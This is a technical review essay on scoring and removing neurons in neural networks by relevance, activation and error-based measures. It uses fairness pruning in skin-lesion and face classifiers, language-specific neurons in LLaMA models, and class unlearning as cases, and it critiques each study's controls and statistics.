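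On Fitzpatrick17k, XTranPrune raised the worst group's F1 score by more than 10 points and lowered the overall score by 2.5. The gap between the best and worst groups, which Ghadiri and colleagues report as a fraction of the average group score, fell from 0.314 to 0.114. With six skin types, these figures imply that the gap shrank from 19–25 points to 8–9, and that the best group's score fell from between 78 and 83.5 to about 77.5. Part of the narrowing therefore came from worse diagnoses for the best-served group, though a hospital might well accept that trade-off.

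### Where the improvement came from

The best evidence that relevance helped is the comparison with versions that used other measures to choose what to prune. On Fitzpatrick17k, pruning by attention maps lowered the worst-performing group's score compared with no pruning, while pruning by plain LRP raised it by 10 points. Multiplying relevance by the gradient raised it slightly more.

However, each version changes the score in both networks at once. A better score might help by protecting the right entries for diagnosis, by finding the right entries for skin tone, or both. Pruning by gradients cut the overall F1 score to 59.72%, which suggests that it protected the wrong entries. Testing whether the skin-tone network contributes anything would require keeping the protection step and pruning random entries from the unprotected 20%, which Ghadiri and colleagues don't report doing.

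The skin-tone network's contribution is open to doubt because the researchers trained the two networks separately. Swapping two heads in the same layer of a transformer, along with their weights, does not change what it computes, so the third head in one network need not do the same job as the third head in the other. An entry's relevance to skin tone in the second network may therefore have nothing to do with its role in the first. Only the image positions correspond, and this helps little because each entry links two fixed positions, while a lesion can lie anywhere in the photograph.

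A unit that detects skin tone does not necessarily cause unequal diagnoses. Inflammation often looks red on light skin and brown or purple on dark skin, so a classifier may need information about skin tone to interpret the colour correctly. Removing that information could make the diagnoses less equal.

A relevance contrast avoids both problems because it compares relevance to the diagnosis between groups within the diagnosis network. XTranPrune doesn't calculate one. The nearest equivalent is *FairPrune*, which scores each parameter of one network separately for two groups. It uses second derivatives to estimate how much removing a parameter would raise each group's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), then prunes parameters that matter for the privileged group but not for the unprivileged one. A related method, FairGRAPE, also scores each weight for every group, but tries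 to preserve the groups' relative importance as it prunes, according to *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025).

Ghadiri and colleagues compared XTranPrune with FairPrune on Fitzpatrick17k, where FairPrune scored 57.86% for the worst group and 0.707 for equality of opportunity. But this is a weak test of the two scoring methods, because the type of network and the software also differ. In their reply to the peer reviewers, they explain that FairPrune's code was not public, so they wrote their own version and ran it on ResNet18 instead of the original VGG-11.

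The unpruned ResNet18 had a worst-group F1 score of 68.46%, less than a point below XTranPrune's, and a slightly higher overall score. On this measure, pruning mostly repaired a weakness in the transformer that ResNet18 did not share. The gain in equality of opportunity is stronger evidence for pruning, since ResNet18 reached only 0.639.

The ablation gave different results on PAD-UFES-20, where plain LRP made both fairness measures worse than no pruning, and attention maps matched XTranPrune's worst-group score to within 0.01 points. These figures rest on very few patients. Ghadiri and colleagues list only 10 images of the darkest skin type they included, none of them melanomas, so a test set with a fifth of the images would contain about two. Fitzpatrick17k has only 44 benign tumours for the darkest type, or about nine in the test set, so a single tumour changes the share of them that the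 network finds by 11 percentage points.

Repeated runs would show how much of this is noise, but the researchers give one value per method, with no error bars. They decided when to stop pruning by checking equality of opportunity on a "validation set", but describe only a split into training and test images. If they used the test images for this, the reported improvement in equality of opportunity is too favourable.

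### Activations that change with the attribute

Another approach is to change only the protected attribute of an input and see which activations change. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, did this for photographs of faces with a tool called DeepFAIT. They trained an image generator to change the apparent race or gender of a face while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They gave both versions to a network that identifies celebrities, and counted the pair as unfair if the network named two different people. For each neuron, they used a statistical test to check whether its activation changed by different amounts in fair and unfair pairs.

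Between 65% and 100% of the neurons in each of the network's five deepest layers were "fairness-related" by this test. A test on thousands of pairs can detect very small differences, so passing it means little. The strength of the relationship varied widely and was high for only a few neurons.

The baselines for DeepFAIT included DeepImportance, a tool that ranks neurons by their LRP relevance. Zhang and colleagues took each method's top neuron in the last hidden layer and plotted its activation changes for fair and unfair pairs. The two kinds of pair differed most for the neurons that DeepFAIT chose, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that DeepFAIT is better at finding fairness-related neurons. But DeepFAIT chooses neurons by this same difference, which made the result almost guaranteed. DeepImportance ranks neurons by their contribution to individual predictions, not by how that contribution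 changes between two versions of a face. A fairer baseline would have run LRP on both versions and subtracted the relevances. The comparison also covered only one neuron per ranking and removed no neurons, so it doesn't show which neurons the unfair predictions depend on.

A second comparison of DeepImportance and DeepFAIT used coverage, the share of a predefined set of internal states that a collection of test images produces. Coverage should rise when the collection includes unfair pairs. In an age classifier tested for race, it rose from 25.3% to 29.7% with DeepImportance and from 32.5% to 46.1% with one of DeepFAIT's measures, which supports the conclusion that DeepImportance is less sensitive. The result was less clear for the celebrity network. DeepImportance's coverage started low because there were 131,072 combinations of states to cover, and it rose only from 0.78% to 1.10%. But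 that was a relative increase of 41%, compared with 27% for the same DeepFAIT measure.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, applied the idea of paired inputs to language models and did remove the neurons. Their prompts differ in one attribute, for example describing a job applicant as Christian in one version and Muslim in the other. A neuron's BiasScore is the absolute difference between its average activations on the two versions, averaged over all the pairs P:

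BiasScore = (1/|P|) Σ |mean activation on version 1 − mean activation on version 2|

The researchers zeroed the neurons with the highest scores and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so. Others do contain it. The bias measure is positive if the model's answers lean towards the stereotype and negative if they lean the other way. These are the results for religion:

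| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing five neurons from the smaller model reduced its bias on ambiguous questions, but removing 40 increased it beyond the original level. In the larger model, removing 20 neurons reversed the bias on answerable questions. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in the formula. The formula measures how strongly a neuron responds to the attribute, but not whether the response strengthens or weakens the stereotype, so the selected neurons include both kinds. They contrast this with an earlier study of the language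 model BERT by Voria and colleagues, which used integrated gradients to choose neurons that contribute to completing a sentence with the stereotyped group. Zeroing those neurons consistently made the stereotyped completion less likely.

The explanation is plausible, but some of the changes may have little to do with religion. All the ambiguous scores in the table are multiples of 1/600 after rounding, which suggests a test of 600 questions. If so, zeroing five neurons in the smaller model shifted the balance by only 10 answers. In a third model, Salamandra-2B, zeroing five neurons chosen for *age* moved the ambiguous religion score on a Spanish version of the test from −9.72% to −14.81%. Martra and colleagues connect this to the overlap between the neurons selected for different attributes. Zeroing random neurons from the same layer would show how far the score moves when the neurons aren't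 chosen for any attribute.

BiasScore also doesn't measure how an activation affects the rest of the network. In the smaller model, the top neuron for religion scored 32% higher than the next, yet zeroing it hardly changed the overall bias. Martra and colleagues infer that other neurons compensated. But the neuron may have small outgoing weights, in which case zeroing it would have little effect even without compensation.

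Like other scores based on activation, BiasScore changes when a neuron is rescaled in a way that leaves every output the same. Martra and colleagues found the highest average score in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute, and concluded that bias is concentrated there. Larger activations in the final layer could produce the same pattern.

With up to 20 neurons zeroed, the smaller model retained an average of 99.49% of its scores on general tests. This finding does not depend on the direction of the effects. It means such removals can be tried with little risk to general performance. It is weaker evidence that bias and general ability use separate neurons, because removing almost any 20 of the model's 131,072 neurons of this kind would probably have little effect on its scores.

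### Scores based on errors

An engineer usually wants fewer wrong diagnoses for the worst-served group, and neither a large activation difference nor a large relevance guarantees an effect on the number of errors. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, measure this effect by removing neurons during the scoring itself. They choose a measure of performance V, such as accuracy on a particular set of people, and switch off the neurons one at a time in a random order. A neuron's score is the average drop in V at the moment of its removal, over many random orders:

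φᵢ = average of [V(remaining neurons with i) − V(remaining neurons without i)]

A negative score means that the network tends to perform better without the neuron. The average includes networks that have already lost other neurons, so the score also reflects backups. Each unit in the backup pair from earlier scores 0.5, but would score 0 if it were removed only from the complete network.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on a network trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA to classify faces as male or female. The network was 98.0% accurate on CelebA. On PPB, which has equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, its average accuracy was 84.9%, and its accuracy for Black women was 54.7%. Ghorbani and Zou scored all 2,976 filters by their effect on PPB accuracy and removed those with the most negative scores, replacing each filter's output with its average value.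 Accuracy rose to 81.9% for Black women and 91.7% on average across PPB, and fell only slightly on CelebA.

Removing 105 filters chosen by neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons, raised the PPB average to 88.7%. Neuron Shapley achieved a larger increase with far fewer removals. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing an attribution method with actual removal for a demographic group in a single network, but it doesn't show how LRP would have done. In the pruning experiments on ImageNet, LRP found more dispensable filters than integrated gradients did, but finding dispensable filters is a different task from finding harmful ones.

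The reported improvement may be overstated. Ghorbani and Zou chose the filters by their effect on PPB accuracy and then reported PPB accuracy, and their main text does not describe a separate set of faces for the final test. The method also requires a lot of computation. A faster sampling procedure reduced the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000, but LRP can score every neuron with one backward pass per image.

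*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) takes errors into account with less computation. It considers only the weights into the last layer and calculates two numbers for each weight in each group. The first is the gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly a change in the weight would affect the errors. The second is the weight's "forward impact" on the output, which resembles the relevance of a weight. The method selects weights for which no other weight is higher on both numbers, and gives more importance to the group with more errors. In the paper's example, the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men. The error rates are 60% and 20%, so errors on women count about three times as much.

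Openja and colleagues adjust the selected weights instead of removing them. A search procedure tries new values and keeps those that improve a chosen fairness measure without losing much accuracy. Across four face-image datasets and four tabular datasets, this improved fairness more consistently than Arachne, an earlier repair tool not designed for fairness. In their ablation, the results were best when fairness guided both the selection and the adjustment of weights, which is some evidence that the selection matters. They also kept the repair data separate from the training and test data, which makes their results easier to trust than those of Ghorbani and Zou.

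A successful adjustment doesn't prove that the selected weights caused the unfairness. Wang and Veitch made a language model more truthful by editing random attention heads, and a good search over random weights in the last layer might also make a classifier fairer. Openja and colleagues describe an earlier repair method, Faire, that selects neurons with DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. Faire works on tabular data and aims for equal treatment of similar individuals rather than equal error rates across groups.

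### Neurons that matter only for training images

A group score can also be wrong because of the source of its reference samples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that perform badly on uncommon combinations of features. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most land birds on land, so networks learn to rely on the background and often misclassify the two minority groups, land birds on water and waterbirds on land.

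You et al. zeroed the one, two or three channels (called filters above) of a ResNet-50 that had the largest gradients for a group. This changed accuracy on the training images by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, but by no more than 2.15 in the majority groups. The pattern was similar on CelebA's face images, where zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points in the minority group and by 0.26 to 4.85 points in the other three.

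The effect of these few channels on the minority group could almost disappear on new images. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed accuracy for waterbirds on land by 10.72 points on the training images but only 0.31 on the test images. You et al. interpret this as memorisation, meaning that the channels help the network recall particular training images and do little to help it recognise the group in general. The other minority group fits this interpretation less well, because its accuracy changed by 1.63 points on the training images and 2.17 on the test images.

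Selecting channels by the size of their weights uses no information about the minority group, because the weights are the same for every group. Yet it produced much the same contrast between minority and majority groups as selecting by gradients. A large effect on one group therefore doesn't show that a group-specific score was needed to find the channel.

The network's predictions for the minority groups may be easier to disrupt. The network classified about 97% of the majority's training images correctly, but only 48% and 70% of those in the two minority groups. If many minority images lie close to the boundary between the two classes, almost any damage to the network will change their classification. You et al. also replaced the selected channels with random values and added noise to them, but these tests altered the same channels. Zeroing randomly chosen channels would have tested this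 explanation directly.

A group's relevance scores are best computed on images that the network didn't train on. This can be difficult when one group has far fewer images than the others. Ghadiri and colleagues computed their scores on training images, so some of the entries they pruned may have mattered only for those images, although they measured the improvement on test images.

### What a relevance contrast adds

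The advantage of a relevance contrast over an activation difference is clearest in the small network from earlier, where f = 2h1 + h2 − h3 is 4 for group A and 5 for group B. Suppose the engineer wants to close this gap of −1 by removing one neuron.

| Neuron removed | Unsigned activation difference | Relevance, A minus B | Output for A | Output for B | Remaining gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
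| None | – | – | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| h1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| h2 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The activation difference ranks h2 first, but removing h2 reverses the gap, much as removing 20 neurons did in the larger Llama model. The activation difference also gives h1 and h3 the same score, although removing h1 triples the gap and removing h3 closes it. Subtracting a neuron's relevance contrast from the original gap correctly gives the gap after that neuron is removed. For h3, this is −1 − (−1) = 0.

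The contrast works because it keeps the sign, includes the outgoing weights and refers to a particular output. Under the basic rule, it also doesn't depend on how the neurons are scaled. It is exact here only because the neurons feed directly into a linear output, and in earlier layers it can fail wherever relevance itself does. It also measures the gap between the groups' scores, which can differ from the gap between their error rates. If the network already diagnoses every patient in both groups correctly, closing a gap in the melanoma score doesn't improve any diagnosis. A method that counts errors, such as Neuron Shapley, may therefore still choose better neurons if the engineer has enough compute to run it.

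None of these studies tests a relevance contrast directly. Ghadiri and colleagues compared LRP with other scores, but took the skin-tone scores from a second network. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from a single network, but did not test LRP. Zhang and colleagues included an LRP ranking, but removed nothing. A direct test would rank the neurons of one diagnosis network by relevance contrast, FairPrune's score, activation difference and Neuron Shapley. It would then remove the same number of neurons under each ranking and count the errors in every group, using patients whose data did not inform the rankings. It should also include random neurons and those with the largest weights, since You and colleagues found large effects on minority groups without using group information.

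## Experiments with languages and image classes

In experiments with languages and image classes, unlike in the fairness studies, researchers rank the neurons of a single network by their LRP relevance for one group, remove the highest-ranked ones, and measure how much worse the network performs on that group and on the others. These groups are also easier to work with because it is clear which examples belong to them, such as which texts are Vietnamese, and there are plenty of examples.

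### Neurons for three languages

Le and Li tested their method, CRANE, on LLaMA2-7B-Base, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ran AttnLRP on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts and scored the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. For each language, they selected candidate neurons by kurtosis. They then masked these neurons by setting their outputs to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. The English test (MMLU) and the Chinese test (C-Eval) use exam questions, while the Vietnamese test (Belebele) uses questions about short passages.

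They compared CRANE with random masks of the same size and with an activation-based method called LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced LAPE. It records how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language k, rescales these frequencies into shares pₖ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

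LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one language. A neuron that is active on 60% of Chinese tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Vietnamese tokens has shares of about 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and an entropy of 0.51. A neuron that is equally active in all three has the maximum entropy, 1.10. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that are rarely active in any language. Like BiasScore, LAPE does not measure a neuron's effect on the output.

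The table gives accuracy on each test. "Random, English" means a random set of the same size as the English set.

| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | – |
| LAPE, English | 0.458 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
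| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| Random, English | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Random, Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |

The last column is a measure that Le and Li call LangSpec-F1. It combines two fractions, counting any rise in accuracy as a drop of zero:

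precision = target's drop / (target's drop + largest drop in another language)

recall = target's drop / target's original accuracy

selectivity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 0.149 in Vietnamese, 0.106 in English and 0.065 in Chinese. Precision is therefore 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.106) = 0.584, recall is 0.149 / 0.372 = 0.400, and selectivity is 0.475.

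That is the highest selectivity in the table, yet the mask lowered English accuracy by almost a quarter. The English mask was hardly selective, lowering accuracy by 24% in both English and Vietnamese and by 19% in Chinese. The Chinese mask lowered Vietnamese accuracy by more than twice as much as Chinese accuracy, and its selectivity of 0.078 was about half that of a random set (0.153). Le and Li nevertheless conclude that CRANE is more selective than both alternatives in every language and on every test.

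The measure also ignores guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 0.25. With its Vietnamese neurons masked, the model scored 0.223 in Vietnamese, no better than guessing. If its accuracy had stopped at exactly 0.25, selectivity would have been 0.41 instead of 0.475, although the model would have been just as incapable of answering. It is more informative to ask how much of the original lead over guessing each mask removed:

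| CRANE neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | 122% |

By this measure, the English mask did the least damage to English, and all three masks hurt Vietnamese most. Vietnamese may be the model's most fragile language, since it made up only 0.08% of LLaMA-2's training text, but that can't be the whole explanation because the random masks usually hurt Vietnamese least. Another possible explanation is that CRANE selects neurons that the model needs for reading a passage in any language. Only the Vietnamese test required reading a passage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the task.

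### Written answers and the chat model

Le and Li also had the masked model answer open-ended questions, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10. They then applied the same masks to LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model with further training for conversation, without recomputing the relevances. These are the selectivity scores:

| Neurons masked | Base model, written answers | Chat model, multiple choice | Chat model, written answers |
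|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 0.534 | 0.107 | 0.296 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.458 | 0.015 | 0.152 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.132 | 0.432 | 0.398 |
| LAPE, highest of three | 0.106 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Random, English | 0.441 | – | – |
| Random, Chinese | 0.142 | – | – |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.075 | – | – |

For the base model, the Vietnamese set went from the most selective on multiple choice to the least selective on written answers, while the Chinese set, the least selective on multiple choice, did well on written answers. Masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the average rating by 1.10 points in English but only 0.21 in Vietnamese, where the rating started at 1.93 and had little room to fall. Masking one of the random sets lowered the Chinese rating by 0.94 points, slightly more than masking CRANE's Chinese set did. A set of neurons can therefore seem specific to a language on one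 test and not on another.

The best evidence for CRANE comes from the Vietnamese set in the chat model. Masking it cut Vietnamese accuracy from 0.407 to 0.287, but English accuracy only from 0.472 to 0.443. The Vietnamese rating fell by 2.07 points and the English rating by 0.07, though the Chinese rating fell by 1.31. The English set was again not specific to English, since masking it lowered the English rating by 2.04 points and the Vietnamese rating by 3.77. Le and Li report no results for random masks in the chat model, so we don't know how much damage masking any set of this size would do.

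### Why the activation-based neurons seemed not to matter

Masking the LAPE neurons damaged the base model less than masking random ones, which is surprising given Tang and colleagues' original results. When they zeroed 1% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in the target language. In the 70-billion-parameter version, masking the Chinese neurons lowered the rating of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while masking random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

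Part of the explanation may be that multiple-choice accuracy changes only when the model picks a different option, while perplexity reflects every change in the predicted probabilities. The number of masked neurons could matter even more. Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for the smaller model add up to only 95 English neurons out of about 352,000. Le and Li report that all methods masked equal numbers of neurons, but don't say how many. Their random masks lowered English accuracy by up to 3.3 percentage points, which suggests that they masked far more than 95 neurons.

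*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better-controlled test on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The test uses the same task, Belebele, in all seven languages studied, and replaces a neuron's activation with its average in the other languages rather than with zero. LAPE was selective here, since replacing the activations of the neurons it picked lowered accuracy by 2.75 percentage points in the target language and 0.07 in the others. The paper's own method, which compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, picked fewer neurons, but replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 4.94 points in the target language and left it essentially unchanged in the others.

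The researchers also shifted randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the model's prediction error in the target language only about 1% as much as shifting the selected neurons did, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. Most of the English neurons they found have a negative average activation in English text, and LAPE misses such neurons because it counts only positive activations.

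These results weaken the case for relevance over activation, because an activation-based method did less damage than CRANE but did it much more selectively. The models and interventions differ, however, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two scores. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ranked neurons both ways in experiments on 17 models, mainly using gradient times activation, a close relative of LRP. They could locate language-specific neurons, but the asymmetry between Chinese and English reversed when they ranked neurons by differences in activation instead.

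### Finding the stable neurons for an image class

CRANE looks for neurons whose relevance is uneven across texts. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, instead look for neurons that are relevant to nearly every image of a class. Their aim is machine unlearning, which means removing what a trained model learned from particular data without retraining it from scratch. The method has four steps:

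1. Collect a few dozen images of the class that the network didn't train on. For the handwritten digit 1, they used 36.
2. Run LRP on each image and list the k neurons with the highest relevance in one fully connected layer near the output.
3. Count how many of the lists each neuron appears in.
4. Set the incoming weights of the neurons with the highest counts to zero.

For n images, the count for neuron p is

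C(p) = Σⱼ [1 if p is among the top k for image j, otherwise 0]

Two neurons from the first section have the same average relevance, although one has a relevance of 1 for every patient and the other has 100 for a single patient in a hundred. Counting the patients for whom each neuron is in the top k distinguishes them. If a relevance of 1 is enough to reach the top k, the first neuron has a count of 100 and the second a count of 1.

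The length of the lists matters, though. In the digit network, masking 12% of the layer lowered accuracy on the digit 1 from 99% to 13% when each list contained 50 neurons, but only to 89% when it contained 100. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the less relevant neurons that longer lists include. Ties may also have contributed. A neuron's count cannot exceed the number of images, and with longer lists more neurons reach this maximum, so the count can't rank them. Average relevance could break the ties.

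The table gives results for LRP with the ε-rule. Mini-ImageNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Images | Share of layer masked | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Average accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20% | 99% → 0.1% | 98% → 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 99% → 3% | 98% → 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 96% → 1% | 82% → 81% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 10% | 88% → 0% | 83% → 83% |

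This is far more selective than anything in the CRANE experiments. The layer's position helps, because if the layer feeds the class scores directly, a neuron's relevance equals the effect of removing it. The method then removes the neurons that consistently contribute most to the class's score. The γ- and αβ-rules gave nearly the same results as the ε-rule.

Even so, masking a few of the most stable neurons did little harm. In the digit network, masking the most stable 4% of the layer left accuracy on the digit 1 at 99%, and masking 8% still left it at 64%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the remaining neurons can compensate until too many are masked.

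The experiments don't include a comparison with random neurons or the most active ones. The closest thing to a control is a comparison with PatternAttribution, another attribution method. Masking 20% of the neurons in the digit network's layer left accuracy on the digit 1 at 83% when they were selected with one version of PatternAttribution, and at 0.1% when they were selected with LRP. So the choice of neurons mattered, at least in this network.

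The results also depended on how the neurons were altered. Adding random noise to the selected neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, instead of masking them, left accuracy on the target class at 95% and cut the average for the other classes to 79%. Masking the neurons selected by relevance erased the class's predictions, but other ways of disturbing them did not necessarily do so.

### What an accuracy of zero leaves in place

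A network can stop predicting a class and still contain nearly all the information needed to recognise it. Abdul Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) show this in *UnAct* with a method that repeatedly weakens the units that respond most to images of the class. On ResNet-18, they chose units by average activation, without using relevance or gradients. Accuracy on the class fell to zero, and average accuracy on the other classes stayed within 1.15 percentage points of what a network retrained without the class achieved.

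Setting the class's output score to zero worked about as well. After every method tested on ResNet-18, a simple linear classifier could still recognise the forgotten class from the activations of the last hidden layer. It scored at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues didn't run this test. They argue that disabling only the output would suppress a class without unlearning it, but their accuracy figures can't rule out that masking the layer below also only suppresses it.

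However, weakening a vision transformer's most active neurons barely affected its recognition of the class. Abdul Muizz and colleagues therefore scored each neuron by its direct contribution to the class's logit, which depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation. With this score, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 98% to 5%, but average accuracy on the other classes was 6.5 points lower than in a retrained network. The contribution score resembles relevance but ignores paths through later blocks. The result suggests that taking the output into account helps most when a neuron's activation is a poor predictor of its effect on the class score.

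Random controls can change the interpretation of an unlearning result. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, studied a method that retrains only the weights with the largest gradients for the class. When they instead retrained an equal number of randomly chosen weights, keeping everything else the same, the forgotten class was just as recoverable from the network's internal activations. The gradient-based selections for different classes also overlapped heavily, so they weren't very specific to each class.

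### Groups that use the same neurons

Chang and colleagues measured how much the neurons for different classes overlapped. They selected a set for each of ten classes and found that no neuron belonged to all ten, which they took as evidence that each class has its own path through the network. But ten random sets of these sizes would almost never have a neuron in common either. The overlap between pairs of classes is more informative:

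| Images | Neurons per class | Overlap of the closest pair | Expected for two random sets | Most classes sharing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80 | 34 | 13 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 178 | 78 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 400 | 189 | 39 | 9 |

The closest of the 45 pairs should exceed the expected value somewhat, but probably not by a factor of two to five. A neuron that serves nine of ten classes is also very unlikely to arise by chance. Because the method counts relevance only within the target class, it doesn't exclude such neurons.

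Removing shared neurons should hurt the most closely related classes, and an average can hide this. For CIFAR-100, Chang and colleagues report only the average for the other 99 classes, which fell by about one percentage point. A small loss in every class could produce that drop, but so could the complete loss of one. Le and Li's selectivity measure is better here because it uses the largest drop in any other language.

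The neurons for related languages overlap too. In the larger LLaMA-2, masking Spanish neurons lowered the ratings of Spanish answers by 1.50 points and French answers by 1.62. Tang and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, probably because the two languages share characters. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese also belonged to at least one other language, most often Japanese. If that study had left out Japanese, as Le and Li's did, many of these neurons would have looked specific to Chinese.

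Some of these neurons may respond to the writing system more than to the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues this about multilingual models in general. Of Le and Li's three languages, only Chinese doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so their comparison can't distinguish a neuron for Chinese from a neuron for Chinese characters.

With this much overlap, a large drop in accuracy for the target group is weak evidence that a ranking has found neurons specific to that group. The engineer also needs to measure the drop for every other group, especially those most similar to the target, and the drops that random sets of neurons of the same size produce. For multiple-choice tests, the engineer should divide each drop by how far the group's original accuracy was above chance. Otherwise, a group that starts close to chance can fall all the way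 to chance and still show only a small drop.

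## Do the rankings predict what removal does?

Masking a group's highest-ranked neurons tests only the top of a ranking. An engineer who prunes a network relies on the bottom, which can be wrong even when the top is right. In the paired removal test, a researcher checks both ends by removing the lowest-ranked units from one copy of the network and the same number of the highest-ranked units from another, then comparing the damage. If the ranking is right, the first copy should work almost as well as before and the second should fail.

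Researchers ran removal tests on language networks before they applied such tests to relevance scores. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked the neurons of a translation network by how well their activations correlated across several separately trained models. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, by 15 to 20 points.

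Other rankings failed to predict what removal does. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that in some settings, removing neurons from the bottom of a ranking up worked better than removing them from the top down. Removal also had little effect in these experiments. Removing 50 neurons chosen for Spanish grammatical gender produced errors in only 1% of cases, but shifting the values of 50 neurons from the same ranking produced errors in 49%. Changing the values of neurons may therefore be a good way to change a network's output even if the network can do without them.

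### States the network never met in training

The paired test has a known flaw. Zeroing a large share of a network's units gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, so the network may fail even if the removed units did nothing important. Some researchers retrain the network after each removal to avoid this, but the remaining units can then learn to do what the removed ones did, so the test no longer measures what the original network depended on.

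The flaw matters less to an engineer who plans to use the pruned network without retraining than to someone who wants to conclude that the intact network relies on the removed units. The strange inputs will also occur when the engineer uses the pruned network.

Two controls help to separate the effect of removing the chosen units from the effect of removing any units. The first removes an equal number of random units from the whole network. But these are spread evenly, while the top-ranked units may be mostly in a few layers, and some layers tolerate removal better than others. The second control therefore removes as many random units from each layer as the ranking selects there. If 900 of the top-ranked units are in one layer and 100 are in the next, it removes 900 random units from the first and 100 from the second. A ranking that does no better than this control identifies the right layers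 but picks units within them no better than chance.

Eswar and colleagues add that the shock cancels when they subtract the damage from removing the lowest-ranked units from the damage from removing the highest-ranked ones, because both copies of the network lose the same number of units. This requires the shock to be the same size in both copies. Removing the most relevant units may well push the network into much more unusual states, so the random controls are the better safeguard.

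### Seven rankings of five language models

Eswar and colleagues ran the test on weight rows (the weights that produce one value). They ranked the rows of all attention and feed-forward layers in a single list (1.4 million rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B), set a growing share of them to zero and did no retraining. The seven rankings were:

- LRP, in its AttnLRP version
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero
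- the average of a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients ("combined" below)
- average activation
- average weight size
- a version of Wanda adapted to rows
- random order

The rankings that needed data used 128 short passages from Wikipedia. The table gives perplexity on other Wikipedia text after the lowest-ranked 30% of rows were removed.

| Ranking | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
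|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Combined | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |
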